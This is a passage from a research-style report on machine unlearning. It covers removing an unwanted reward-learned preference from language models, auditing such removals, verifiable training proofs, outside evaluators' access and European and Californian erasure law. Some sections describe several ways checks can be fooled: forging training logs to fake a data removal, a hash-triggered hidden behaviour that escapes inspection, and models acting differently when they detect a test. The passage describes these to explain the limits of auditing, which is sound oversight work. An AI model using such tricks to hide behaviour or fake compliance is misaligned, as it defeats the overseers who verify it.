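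(s²‖PΔ₀‖²/4m) · (1 + g)^(2t).

PΔ₀ is the part of the initial gap that lies in the forget examples' directions, g is the average growth rate in those directions, and s measures how strongly they affect the test predictions. With g = 0.1, the last factor is 6.7 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 50.

If both models were close to the same retrained model, they would be close to each other. They separate exponentially, so at most one of them can match the target. The same conclusion holds, only later, if each model is compared with its own target, retrained in its own order, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the models keep separating.

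The theorem proves less about practice than its title suggests. Squared error has no maximum, so gradient ascent would eventually move even a single model away from any fixed target. Developers therefore stop after a few steps, and we need experiments to find out what happens in those steps.

### Twenty models with the same four lessons

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests with a sentence that starts "Sorry, I can not assist you". They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the others in order, which produced 20 models. They then used three methods to make each model unlearn the refusals: gradient ascent, NPO, and a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

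The table shows how much NPO lowered the average log-probability of the refusal sentence and 20 paraphrases after one pass over the refusal data. A higher figure means more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
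| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |

Every model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last, and this order also led to the least forgetting in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals became more likely. Side effects also depended on the order. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some pairs of Llama models started with nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the retained material, so a developer could not have told them apart by testing them beforehand, yet they diverged during unlearning.

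In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two paraphrases of a compliant answer to each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the paraphrases. In four of the orders, only that paraphrase became less likely. In the two orders that had taught it first, the other paraphrase became less likely too. This suggests that, for a verbal tic, whether unlearning "goblin" also reduces "gremlin" may depend on training history.

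Reward training usually comes late, so the slow forgetting of recent training in these experiments is discouraging for a developer who notices a bad reward immediately. But the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and slower forgetting often went with less damage to other abilities. Yu and colleagues also didn't train the models without the refusal stage, so the results show that the outcomes differ, but not how far each is from its target.

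The stated result covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. It excludes methods that also use retained data, methods that prepare for removal during training, and certified procedures, so it does not apply to the Newton update, sharding, rewinding or noisy fine-tuning. Of the methods described earlier, the closest to those it covers is Liu and colleagues' reverse training of the reward model, which also uses only the offending comparisons.

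Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can't ignore the model's training history, use only the forget set, and still guarantee a model equivalent to a retrained one. A company that knows how it trained its own model can use that history. If it also specifies the order of training, the model without the signal is well defined.

### When the policy writes its own examples

Deleting records from a supervised training set leaves the other records unchanged. Reinforcement learning raises a harder problem because the policy generates the answers it is trained on. A reward that changes the policy can change every later answer, so the retained data would have been different without that reward.

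Suppose a policy mentions goblins in 1% of answers, and a reward bonus doubles the odds with each round of training. By the fourth round, it mentions them in about 75 of every 1,000 answers, where a policy trained without the bonus would mention them in 10. The developer can delete those 75 answers from the log, or keep them and correct their scores. Neither option produces the 1,000 answers that the other policy would have written. Some of those answers were never generated, so removing a forget set from the log can't leave the data that training without the bonus would have produced.

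Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, define deletion in a way that deals with this problem. Their learner meets one user per episode, as a shop's recommendation system might. They define a user as a complete tree of responses, which specifies what that person would do after every possible sequence of recommendations. Deleting a user means replacing them with a fixed dummy user in the same episode. The unlearned models must have exactly the distribution that training with the dummy would have produced, including the effects on all later episodes.

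Their algorithm avoids most of the recalculation this seems to require. Later policies depend on earlier users only through running totals, such as how often each action led to a purchase, and the algorithm adds noise to those totals during training. After a deletion, it computes the corrected total and tests whether adding noise to it could plausibly have produced the old noisy figure. If so, the algorithm keeps that figure and everything that followed, since no later policy would have received different information. If not, it draws a new figure and repeats the learning from that point.

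Let ρ be the most that one user can change the probability of any outcome. The chance of having to repeat any learning over T episodes is then ρ√(2 log₂ T), which is about 6% for ρ = 0.01 and a million episodes. A smaller ρ requires more noise, and the learner makes more mistakes while learning.

This method handles adaptive data, but it is far from usable on a language model. It keeps a count for every situation the learner can be in, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten pieces. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open the case where a model must generalise between situations, as a neural network does. The saving in computation also depends on removing one user at a time. A reward term acts in every episode in which it applies, so removing it would mean repeating nearly all the training from its first use.

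Repeating the learning also requires the later users to respond again. The developer can run a reward model on the new answers, but when the scores come from people, as with the thumbs-up ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o update, nobody can find out how those people would have rated answers they never saw.

Other work on removal avoids the difficulty or has a different aim. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an (ε, δ) guarantee for choosing the best of several options from a log that was complete before learning began, so the learner never influences its own data. It also assumes that the choice of records to delete doesn't depend on their rewards, which rules out a search for an unwanted preference. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) removes a whole environment by training the agent to earn less reward there. An agent that had never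 seen the environment might still do fairly well in it, so training for poor performance is different from making the agent ignorant of the environment. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also note that the method has no theoretical guarantee. No certificate seems to exist yet for a neural-network policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Where the forget set would end

The reward's influence extends further when a company trains its next model on the policy's answers, as OpenAI did in the goblin case. Without the reward, those answers would have been different, and so would the next model and its answers.

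Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, prove how much must be recomputed to remove such a trail of influence from a smaller system, the working state of an AI agent during one long session. The state includes the conversation, the agent's own summaries of it, its plans and its cached computations. Suppose an unwanted item enters at step τ of T. Everything before τ is exactly as it would have been without the item. Each later step reads the whole state, so unless someone can trace influence word by word, nothing produced from step τ onwards can be certified clean. Exact removal takes at least T − τ + 1 recomputed steps in the worst case, and restoring the last clean state and replaying the rest achieves this minimum.

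Their tests give a reason to take the strict rule seriously. Leaks were as common after deleting the stored memory of an item as after doing nothing. Removing the item's text from the source wasn't enough either, because the agent's summaries had paraphrased it. When the agent was supposed to forget a user preference, it still acted on that preference in 80% of sessions, though it never printed the forbidden words.

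Yao and colleagues' proof covers an agent's temporary state, not a model's weights, but the reasoning also applies to a chain of training runs. If a company trains ten models, each partly on answers from the one before, and the bad reward enters with the fourth, then a strict certificate requires retraining the last seven. The forget set then includes everything derived from the training run where the bad reward entered, rather than just a list of records.

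The reward's influence also extends beyond the company's own files. Annotators compared answers that the affected policy wrote, users posted its answers online, and later web crawls collected them. Researchers chose training settings after looking at the policy's results. Taken literally, a world without the reward would differ in all these ways, and no developer could rebuild it, so somebody has to decide where the forget set ends.

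Perhaps the influence fades by itself, in which case the boundary could be wherever the remainder is small enough to hide. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, develop a theory of certified unlearning for models that learn tasks in sequence. Each task pulls the weights towards the previous ones with strength λ, much as in Yu and colleagues' theorem. The target is definite: the same procedure, run in the same order on the tasks that remain. If κ is the smallest curvature of the loss and L limits the size of its gradient, a task's remaining effect on the weights after j further tasks is at most

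(L/λ) · q^j, where q = λ/(κ + λ).

With κ = λ = 1, each new task halves the bound, so after ten tasks it is about a thousandth of its original size. The developer can then leave the weights alone and add only enough noise to cover the remaining bound. The dilemma in the title is that a larger λ protects old skills but also preserves the influence of tasks the developer may want to remove.

In a deep network κ is often negative. With κ = −0.5 and λ = 1, q is 2, and the bound grows a thousandfold over ten tasks instead of shrinking. Hu and colleagues therefore also adapt the Newton method. They store curvature information for each task and use it to carry a correction through the later tasks. They tested both methods on 30 image-classification tasks, training only a small network of about 420,000 weights on top of a pretrained one. The correction ended at a distance of 0.009 from the retrained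 weights, compared with 0.084 for fading alone. The whole sequence took 269 seconds, compared with 951 for the version that retrained. Deleting the same tasks in a less convenient order roughly doubled the final error of the more accurate variant.

This is the closest existing theory to what a developer with a long training pipeline needs, but it takes the later tasks' data as given. If the affected model wrote some of those data, each batch of them reintroduces the influence at full strength, and the bound doesn't count it. Fading influence could therefore justify a boundary only for a developer that doesn't train on its models' own answers or has filtered them well.

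### Declaring the counterfactual

The target can still be defined in principle, but somebody has to choose the definition. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) is an extreme example of this approach. Its training system logs the order of the examples, every random seed and every learning rate. To remove some records, the system returns to a checkpoint from before their first use and replays the log, replacing each removed record with a blank example of zero weight and keeping everything else the same.

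The replay exactly matched a separate run of the same declared procedure. After a random 5% of the records were removed for Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the two runs had bit-for-bit identical weights and optimiser states. They shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code could affect both, but the target was fully defined.

The experiments also confirm that a declaration has to specify exactly how records are left out of training. On a smaller model, Abdullah X compared the blank examples with two other ways of leaving out the same records: shortening the batches that had contained them, and repacking the remaining records into full batches. All three methods trained on the same retained data but produced different weights. The way the loss is averaged also matters, because dividing a batch's total loss by its number of examples gives each remaining example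 more influence when others are removed. None of these procedures is wrong, but a claim of exact removal means little until the developer says which one it refers to.

Fixing the seed picks out a single model, but the (ε, δ) definition compares distributions, so a developer can declare the whole random procedure instead. This is the better choice when judging a behaviour. If repeated clean runs mention goblins in 0.8% to 1.3% of answers, an edited model at 1.2% is acceptable, even though it doesn't match any particular run.

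The drawback is that the replay can take almost as long as the original training. If m records are scattered at random through one pass of training, the replay has to cover on average about m/(m + 1) of it, which is half for a single record, 95% for 20 and 99.9% for a thousand. For Pythia 2.8B, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. The method also needs logs from the start of training, and Abdullah X demonstrated it only on single graphics cards, where results are easier to reproduce than on the thousands of processors used to train a large model. As with a rollback, less training has to be repeated if the reward entered late.

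For reinforcement learning, the system would have to generate new answers at each step, because the affected policy wrote the recorded ones. The new answers can differ from the old ones even if the random seeds are the same. Suppose "goblin" covers the range from 0 to 0.45, so a random draw of 0.43 selects it. If the range shrinks to 0.40, the same draw selects the next word on the list, and the rest of the answer changes with it. With fixed seeds, the procedure is still deterministic, so it produces one definite policy. Where people supplied the ratings, the developer would have to specify a substitute, such as a model that predicts their choices.

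A declaration for the goblins might specify starting from the last checkpoint before the Nerdy reward, training with a style reward that is neutral about creatures, regenerating every answer that later went into fine-tuning, and leaving the public web as it is. This describes one random procedure with a definite rate of goblin mentions, but carrying it out would mean repeating months of training.

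## Whether anyone outside the laboratory could check the removal

A developer who has defined "a model without the reward" still has to convince other people that the edited model fits the definition. If OpenAI announced that it had removed the goblin preference from GPT-5.5, an outsider might check whether the company ran the procedure it described, whether the data still influences the weights, or whether the model still brings up goblins. Records or a cryptographic proof could show that the procedure ran, and behavioural tests can put an upper bound on how often the model mentions goblins. The data's influence on the weights is the hardest of the three to check, although it is what an (ε, δ) certificate is about.

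### What a single model can reveal

A certificate compares two probability distributions over models, but a company normally releases only one model for outsiders to inspect. Suppose a particular weight averages 0 over many training runs without the forget set and 1 over runs with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the weight in the deployed model is 0.5, it is equally consistent with training with or without the forget set. An inspector with models from 20 runs could easily tell the two cases apart, because the average weight would have a standard deviation of only 0.22.

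Examining many weights together would help an inspector who knew how retrained models are distributed, but learning that distribution requires retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions of unlearning that rely on a retrained model as "generally not auditable". It replaces the unknown retrained model with a test of statistical independence on the outputs, and proves that a model that passes this test and remains useful satisfies an approximate form of the usual guarantee.

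### Forged training logs

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, raise a more basic problem: training can arrive at the same weights with or without a given record. Most networks learn from small batches of b examples, and each step moves the weights by the batch's average gradient:

w_(t+1) = w_t − (η/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(w_t, x_i).

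Each training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch holds a goblin comparison with gradient 3 and another comparison with gradient 1. Two different comparisons with gradients 2.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so they produce the same step. In what Thudi and colleagues call forging, a developer could replace every batch in the training log that contained the removed data with one that has the same average gradient, and leave all the saved weights alone. The altered log would describe a run that never used the data and ended at exactly the model the developer already had.

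A checker tests such a log by rerunning individual steps and accepting each one if the result is close enough to the next saved weights. The match doesn't have to be exact because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Researchers designed these logs to expose people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief would have to invent the whole run, whereas a developer who only pretends to have removed some data has the genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the data.

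Thudi and colleagues prove that forgeries exist for ordinary batch training under realistic assumptions about the data. They also construct forgeries for standard models and datasets by sampling many batches and keeping the one whose gradient fits best. They conclude that no one can prove from the weights or the log that training never used a record, so a checker can audit only the process. This applies to certified methods too, because someone has to confirm that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

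Their conclusion about checking seems right, but their argument that forging makes it impossible to define unlearning by the resulting weights is less convincing for the (ε, δ) definition. That definition refers to training that draws its batches at random. A forger picks them by hand, and honest training would almost never draw the same sequence. However, an outsider can't tell from an ordinary log how the developer chose the batches. A developer could fix this by publishing a commitment to the data and the random seed before training. A commitment is a short code that ties the developer to a file's exact contents without disclosing them.

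Forging the removal of a preference may also take more work than forging the removal of one record. If 1% of comparisons favour goblins, a random batch of 64 includes at least one such comparison 47% of the time, so the forger has to replace nearly half the batches. If none of the retained comparisons pushes the reward towards goblins, no mixture of them can match the gradient of a batch being replaced. But if indifferent annotators sometimes chose the goblin answer, as in the earlier example with 30,000 comparisons, the forger could fill the replacement batches with those comparisons.

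### Turning guesses into a bound on ε

An auditor who can rerun the developer's training can collect the samples that a single model doesn't provide. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use such reruns to test claims about ε. Their auditor divides a pool of data into m batches. In each run, the auditor trains a model on only the retain set and a random half of the batches, then applies the unlearning method to remove those batches. The auditor then examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches the model was trained on.

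If removal were perfect, these guesses would be no better than chance. A certificate with δ = 0 also limits how good they can be. Whichever half the auditor picked, the distribution of unlearned models is within a factor e^ε of the retrained one, so the distributions for any two choices are within e^(2ε) of each other. If there are M equally likely ways to pick half the batches, the chance of naming the right one is at most

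e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + M − 1).

With six batches, M is 20, and an auditor can expect to name the right half in at most 5% of runs at ε = 0, 28% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. Naming it in most of a long series of runs therefore refutes a claim of ε = 1. With thousands of batches, the auditor judges each one separately and can skip the doubtful ones. A statistical margin allows for lucky guesses, so each reported bound holds with 95% confidence.

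Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on a small image network, using a pool of 4,500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. They drew the pool either at random or mostly from classes missing from the retain set.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, random pool | Lower bound on ε, pool from other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton update | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
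| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |

The bound was about zero at every setting for noisy fine-tuning, the certified method by Koloskova and colleagues, and the bounds were very small for Rewind-to-Delete, which is also certified. The proven bounds for the damped Newton update, the method of Zhang, Dong and colleagues, were already loose. Sarmasarkar and colleagues regard the update's guarantee as valid only for convex losses, and their network's loss isn't convex.

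The result for the Newton update does not quite refute its certificate, because the test assumes δ = 0 and the certificate allows a small δ. With thousands of batches, even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would make the auditor's bound meaningless. Still, a method that leaves such obvious traces removes data poorly. Of the two pools, a goblin forget set is more like the one from other classes, because it has a common theme. The auditor found much less evidence against the Newton update in that pool.

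A low bound is much harder to interpret. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited noisy fine-tuning at settings as weak as ε = 100,000, where the certificate gives no useful guarantee, and still found a bound near zero. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the auditor is bad at guessing. On simple convex problems with a certified ε of 100, the auditor could establish only a lower bound between 1 and 11, depending on the problem and the version of the test. An audit of this kind can never confirm a certificate, though it can refute one, because a better guesser might always find a higher bound.

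The audit also takes a lot of computation. For the uncertified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs of training and unlearning to calibrate the guesses and 10 to test them. For noisy fine-tuning, they used 1,100 runs: 50 to calibrate each of the 20 ways to choose half the batches, and 100 to test. This is feasible for a linear reward model. Retraining took about a minute in Guo and colleagues' film-review test, so 1,100 runs would take about 19 hours. Abdullah X needed 53 minutes to train Pythia 2.8B, and 1,100 runs of that length would take 40 days. Auditing a commercial policy trained by reinforcement learning would take far more computation, and only the developer has the data and code to do the runs.

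Even then, the audit evaluates only the unlearning method, so a company could pass with a sound method and never apply it to the deployed model.

### Proving that the procedure ran

A developer can use cryptography to prove which procedure produced the deployed model without revealing its data. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer commits to a dataset and to the final weights, then proves that running a stated algorithm on that dataset produces those weights. The checker learns only that this statement is true. For a removal, the developer would also prove that the dataset is the original one minus the forget set. If the stated algorithm draws its batches from a seed committed in advance, forged batches fail the check. Thudi and colleagues recommend this general approach, which they call verifiable computation.

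Proving cryptographically that a model was trained as claimed takes a lot of computation because training is long, each step depends on the state left by the last, and the process usually involves randomness, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that, even for a small network learning handwritten digits, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that takes 1.5 seconds on its own. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compile performance figures for later systems and add figures for their own system, which proves something different.

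| What the proof covers | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole training run | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour to commit |
| A whole run with differential privacy | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| One training step | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| One training step | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes |
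| One evaluation on 512 tokens | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| One evaluation on 512 tokens | Language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

At 14.7 minutes per step, proving a thousand steps of VGG-11 would take ten days. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single step of an 8-billion-weight policy would take about eight days. Proofs of training are therefore impractical for the policy. But training the linear reward model is logistic regression, and a head with 2,048 weights is only about twice the size of the model in the first row, so a developer could probably prove that it had retrained the head without the forget set.

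The proofs in the last two rows take little computation because Liang and colleagues leave training out. In their protocol, the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the test. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic inputs and added up the results, so the figures for a full proof are estimates. At 131 seconds each, 3,000 evaluations would take four and a half days to prove. These proofs could make a behavioural test trustworthy even when the developer keeps its weights secret, but they provide no evidence about what the model was trained on. Users would also need some assurance that the developer serves the model it committed to, and other cryptographic systems can prove that a given answer came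 from committed weights.

Replaying a logged training run takes much less computation than proving it. The largest replay described earlier, Abdullah X's on Pythia 2.8B, took 52 minutes and matched exactly, so an auditor need not allow a margin of error that a forger could exploit. The auditor could also replay only a sample of the steps. If 1% of the logged steps were false, 300 steps chosen at random would include at least one false step with 95% probability. But the auditor has to see the private weights and data. Liang and colleagues note that audits by replay either expose these or need a copy of the original computing power.

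Neither a proof nor a replay can show that the developer chose the right forget set. In the goblin case, either could be valid even if the recycled answers were still in the dataset, so someone would have to check where the retained data came from.

### Looking for a hidden preference

A checker could ignore the model's history and try to show that it no longer has the preference. Sampled tests can bound how often the preference appears on ordinary prompts. Ruling it out on every prompt would require inspecting the network itself, and no known method can do that efficiently for every possible network. For example, a network could compute a cryptographic hash of each prompt (a scrambled code that is easy to calculate and very hard to reverse) and mention goblins only if the hash matched a stored value. The checker might notice the comparison in the weights but would have no practical way to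 find the triggering prompt, because there are too many prompts to try.

This worst case requires somebody who wants to hide the behaviour. Nobody designed the goblin preference to escape detection, and OpenAI found it by counting words. A habit that depends on how the model represents its grader would be harder to find, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that a checker should consider nearby weights as well as the current ones, since small changes can restore what a model appears to have forgotten. They prove a limit on this recovery for models with certified unlearning, so a certificate provides assurance about recovery that inspecting the finished model can't.

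Interpretability research tries to read a network's internal workings directly. A complete account of those workings would settle whether a preference remains, but the leading groups have moved away from seeking one. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

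Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and the company bases some of its production monitors on them. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because models increasingly reason without writing out their steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. After an attempted removal, these tools could provide evidence that the preference remains, but failing to detect it would be weak evidence that it was gone.

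### What outside assessors can see

All the stronger checks need things that companies keep private. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Evaluators would also need to see those procedures to check unlearning, if Thudi and colleagues are right that only the process can be audited.

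Outside evaluators' access to AI companies' models widened during 2026. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators who would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions.

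Gyges had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's first results are some evidence against the claim that it is too close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

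The redactions are a bigger obstacle for anyone outside the laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. It might well redact the details of a reward function for the same reason. The public would then learn METR's verdict on a removal but couldn't check the evidence behind it.

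OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company under scoped rules of access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. They would probably need to learn a good deal about the rewards to answer it, but it is unclear whether they will be able to read the reward code. Apollo may publish the limits of its access, so outsiders should eventually find out. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations, which is further from the training data.

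OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Unlike a regulator with legal powers, an embedded assessor sees only what the company has agreed to show.

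For a case like the goblins, as much access as Amodei promised would probably be enough to check the procedure. An assessor could read the code for the Nerdy reward, list the training runs that used it, and trace which fine-tuning answers came from models trained with it. This would catch the recycled answers that a cryptographic proof would miss. To check the remaining influence, the assessor would also need to use the company's computers for long enough to retrain the model without the reward.

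## What privacy law requires, and whether a safety removal could meet it

Unlike embedded assessors, privacy regulators can order a company to delete data and even models. Papers on certified unlearning often cite the right to erasure as their motivation, but the law does not require anything like an (ε, δ) certificate. None of the main European, French or Californian texts mentions ε or δ, or uses equivalence to a retrained model as its test.

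### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the organisation may no longer need the data for their original purpose, or may have processed them unlawfully. The person may also have withdrawn the consent the organisation relied on, or objected to processing that the organisation has no overriding grounds to continue. Exceptions include freedom of expression, public health, legal claims, and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair.

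If a ground for erasure applies and no exception does, Article 17 requires an organisation to erase its own copy of the data, and the text does not mention cost or degree. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps, considering technology and cost, to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants it erased. The "reasonable steps" qualification applies only to this second duty.

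This works well for a database, where a record is either present or absent. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trained model doesn't fit this assumption, because it holds what it learned as statistics spread across its weights. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the model contains personal data at all.

### When a model contains personal data

In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep national regulators' application of the GDPR consistent, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because it may have "absorbed" some of those data in its weights. It counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody will extract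 that person's data directly from the model or that the data will come out in response to queries. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including their cost. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach.

The company must supply the evidence, and the national regulator judges it case by case. The EDPB lists differential privacy, code reviews and resistance to attacks among the things that can count in a company's favour, but it gives no figure for "insignificant". It also cautions that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

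A certificate could supply part of this evidence. Suppose that training without someone's records has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a model that answers a certain prompt with their phone number. After certified removal with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the chance of having such a model is at most about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from δ. A regulator might well call this insignificant. But if the number also appears on a web page in the retain set, both a retrained model and the unlearned one might give it to anyone who asks. The unlearned model would then fail the anonymity test even if ε and δ were both zero.

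A model can also pass the anonymity test when nobody has removed anything from it. A preference learned from ten thousand comparisons can affect every answer a policy gives without revealing anything about the annotators, so the policy may be anonymous even though it depends heavily on their data. A company that trains a model on unlawfully processed data and then makes it anonymous can also keep what the model learned. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR doesn't apply to the anonymous model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation.

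California has also moved towards a test based on outputs. AB 1008, an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2025, clarifies which formats count as personal information under the state's consumer privacy act. They include "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", as quoted in Willkie's *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024* (2024). An earlier version instead listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* analysis.

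The change of wording bears on whether a company could comply by filtering outputs. Under the earlier version, blocking a model's outputs would have left the personal information in the weights. Under the enacted version, a company could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting the information, but others could reply that the model inside the system still is. The clause doesn't settle this or specify what deleting information from an AI system would involve.

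### Retraining, filters and refusals

France's regulator, the CNIL, has published detailed guidance on what a company should do when someone exercises their rights against a model, and it has changed its position on filters. Under the CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a company that still had the training data was to consider retraining unless this would be disproportionate to its own rights, such as its freedom to conduct a business. The guidance did not include output filters as an alternative.

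The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (version dated 5 January 2026) still describes retraining as the most effective technique. Where retraining is disproportionate, it recommends filtering the system's outputs, if the company can show that the filters are effective and that people can't circumvent them. The CNIL had already endorsed robust filters in July 2025, in guidance on whether the GDPR applies to the use of a model at all, according to MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025).

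When the CNIL considers a request, it weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosure against the cost of the remedy. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a company to erase them from a large language model that correctly describes what public figures do. The company may in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, a model for insurers was trained on real cases, and a claimant finds that certain questions bring up the financial settlement of their claim. Here the company must in principle propose a solution.

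A company normally has one month to respond to a request, or three if the request is complex. It can collect several requests and handle them in one round of retraining, using filters in the meantime. The CNIL prefers general rules, such as detecting and masking names, to a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist changes the pattern of outputs, which outsiders could use to work out who is on it.

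The CNIL also warns that if unlearning techniques improve, companies may have to grant requests they can refuse today. A cheaper certified method could therefore increase what the law requires in practice without a change to the legislation.

A company can also refuse on the ground that it can't find the person in the model. The CNIL accepts that companies can't generally identify everything a model has memorised about someone, and suggests that the person may need to supply prompts that bring the data out. Graßhoff and colleagues think this is reasonable given current techniques but warn that companies could use it as a loophole if regulators interpret it too broadly.

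A more basic problem is that filters and other measures applied to outputs may make queries less revealing without lowering the risk that someone with direct access to the model extracts the data, as the EDPB notes. Shrishak's *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025) adds that output filters are easy to circumvent, especially for people who have the model's weights. A developer that publishes its weights probably could not meet the CNIL's condition.

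### Whether anyone can insist on retraining

Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 17 entitles people to full retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues quote an argument by Juliussen and others that it does, because retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, since certified methods exist for linear models and sharding removes data exactly without full retraining. It is nearly correct for whole large language models, which no published certificate seems to cover. But these models also cost the most to retrain, and the CNIL's position is that this cost can justify refusal. A court could still read Article 17 more strictly.

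Shrishak's report, which the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, is closer to the strict reading. Shrishak concludes that retraining implements the right to erasure effectively, while approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees.

Like Bourtoule and colleagues, Shrishak objects that differential privacy still lets each record have some influence on the model. The same objection applies to a certificate with ε = 0.1. Shrishak does offer a compromise for models trained with differential privacy, in which the company deletes each record from its dataset on request and replaces the model once enough requests have accumulated.

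Shrishak also doubts that "indistinguishable from retraining" is the right goal, because training is random and two retrained models can differ. This is a fair criticism of methods that aim to match one particular retrained model, but it applies much less to the (ε, δ) definition, which compares distributions.

### Orders to delete whole models

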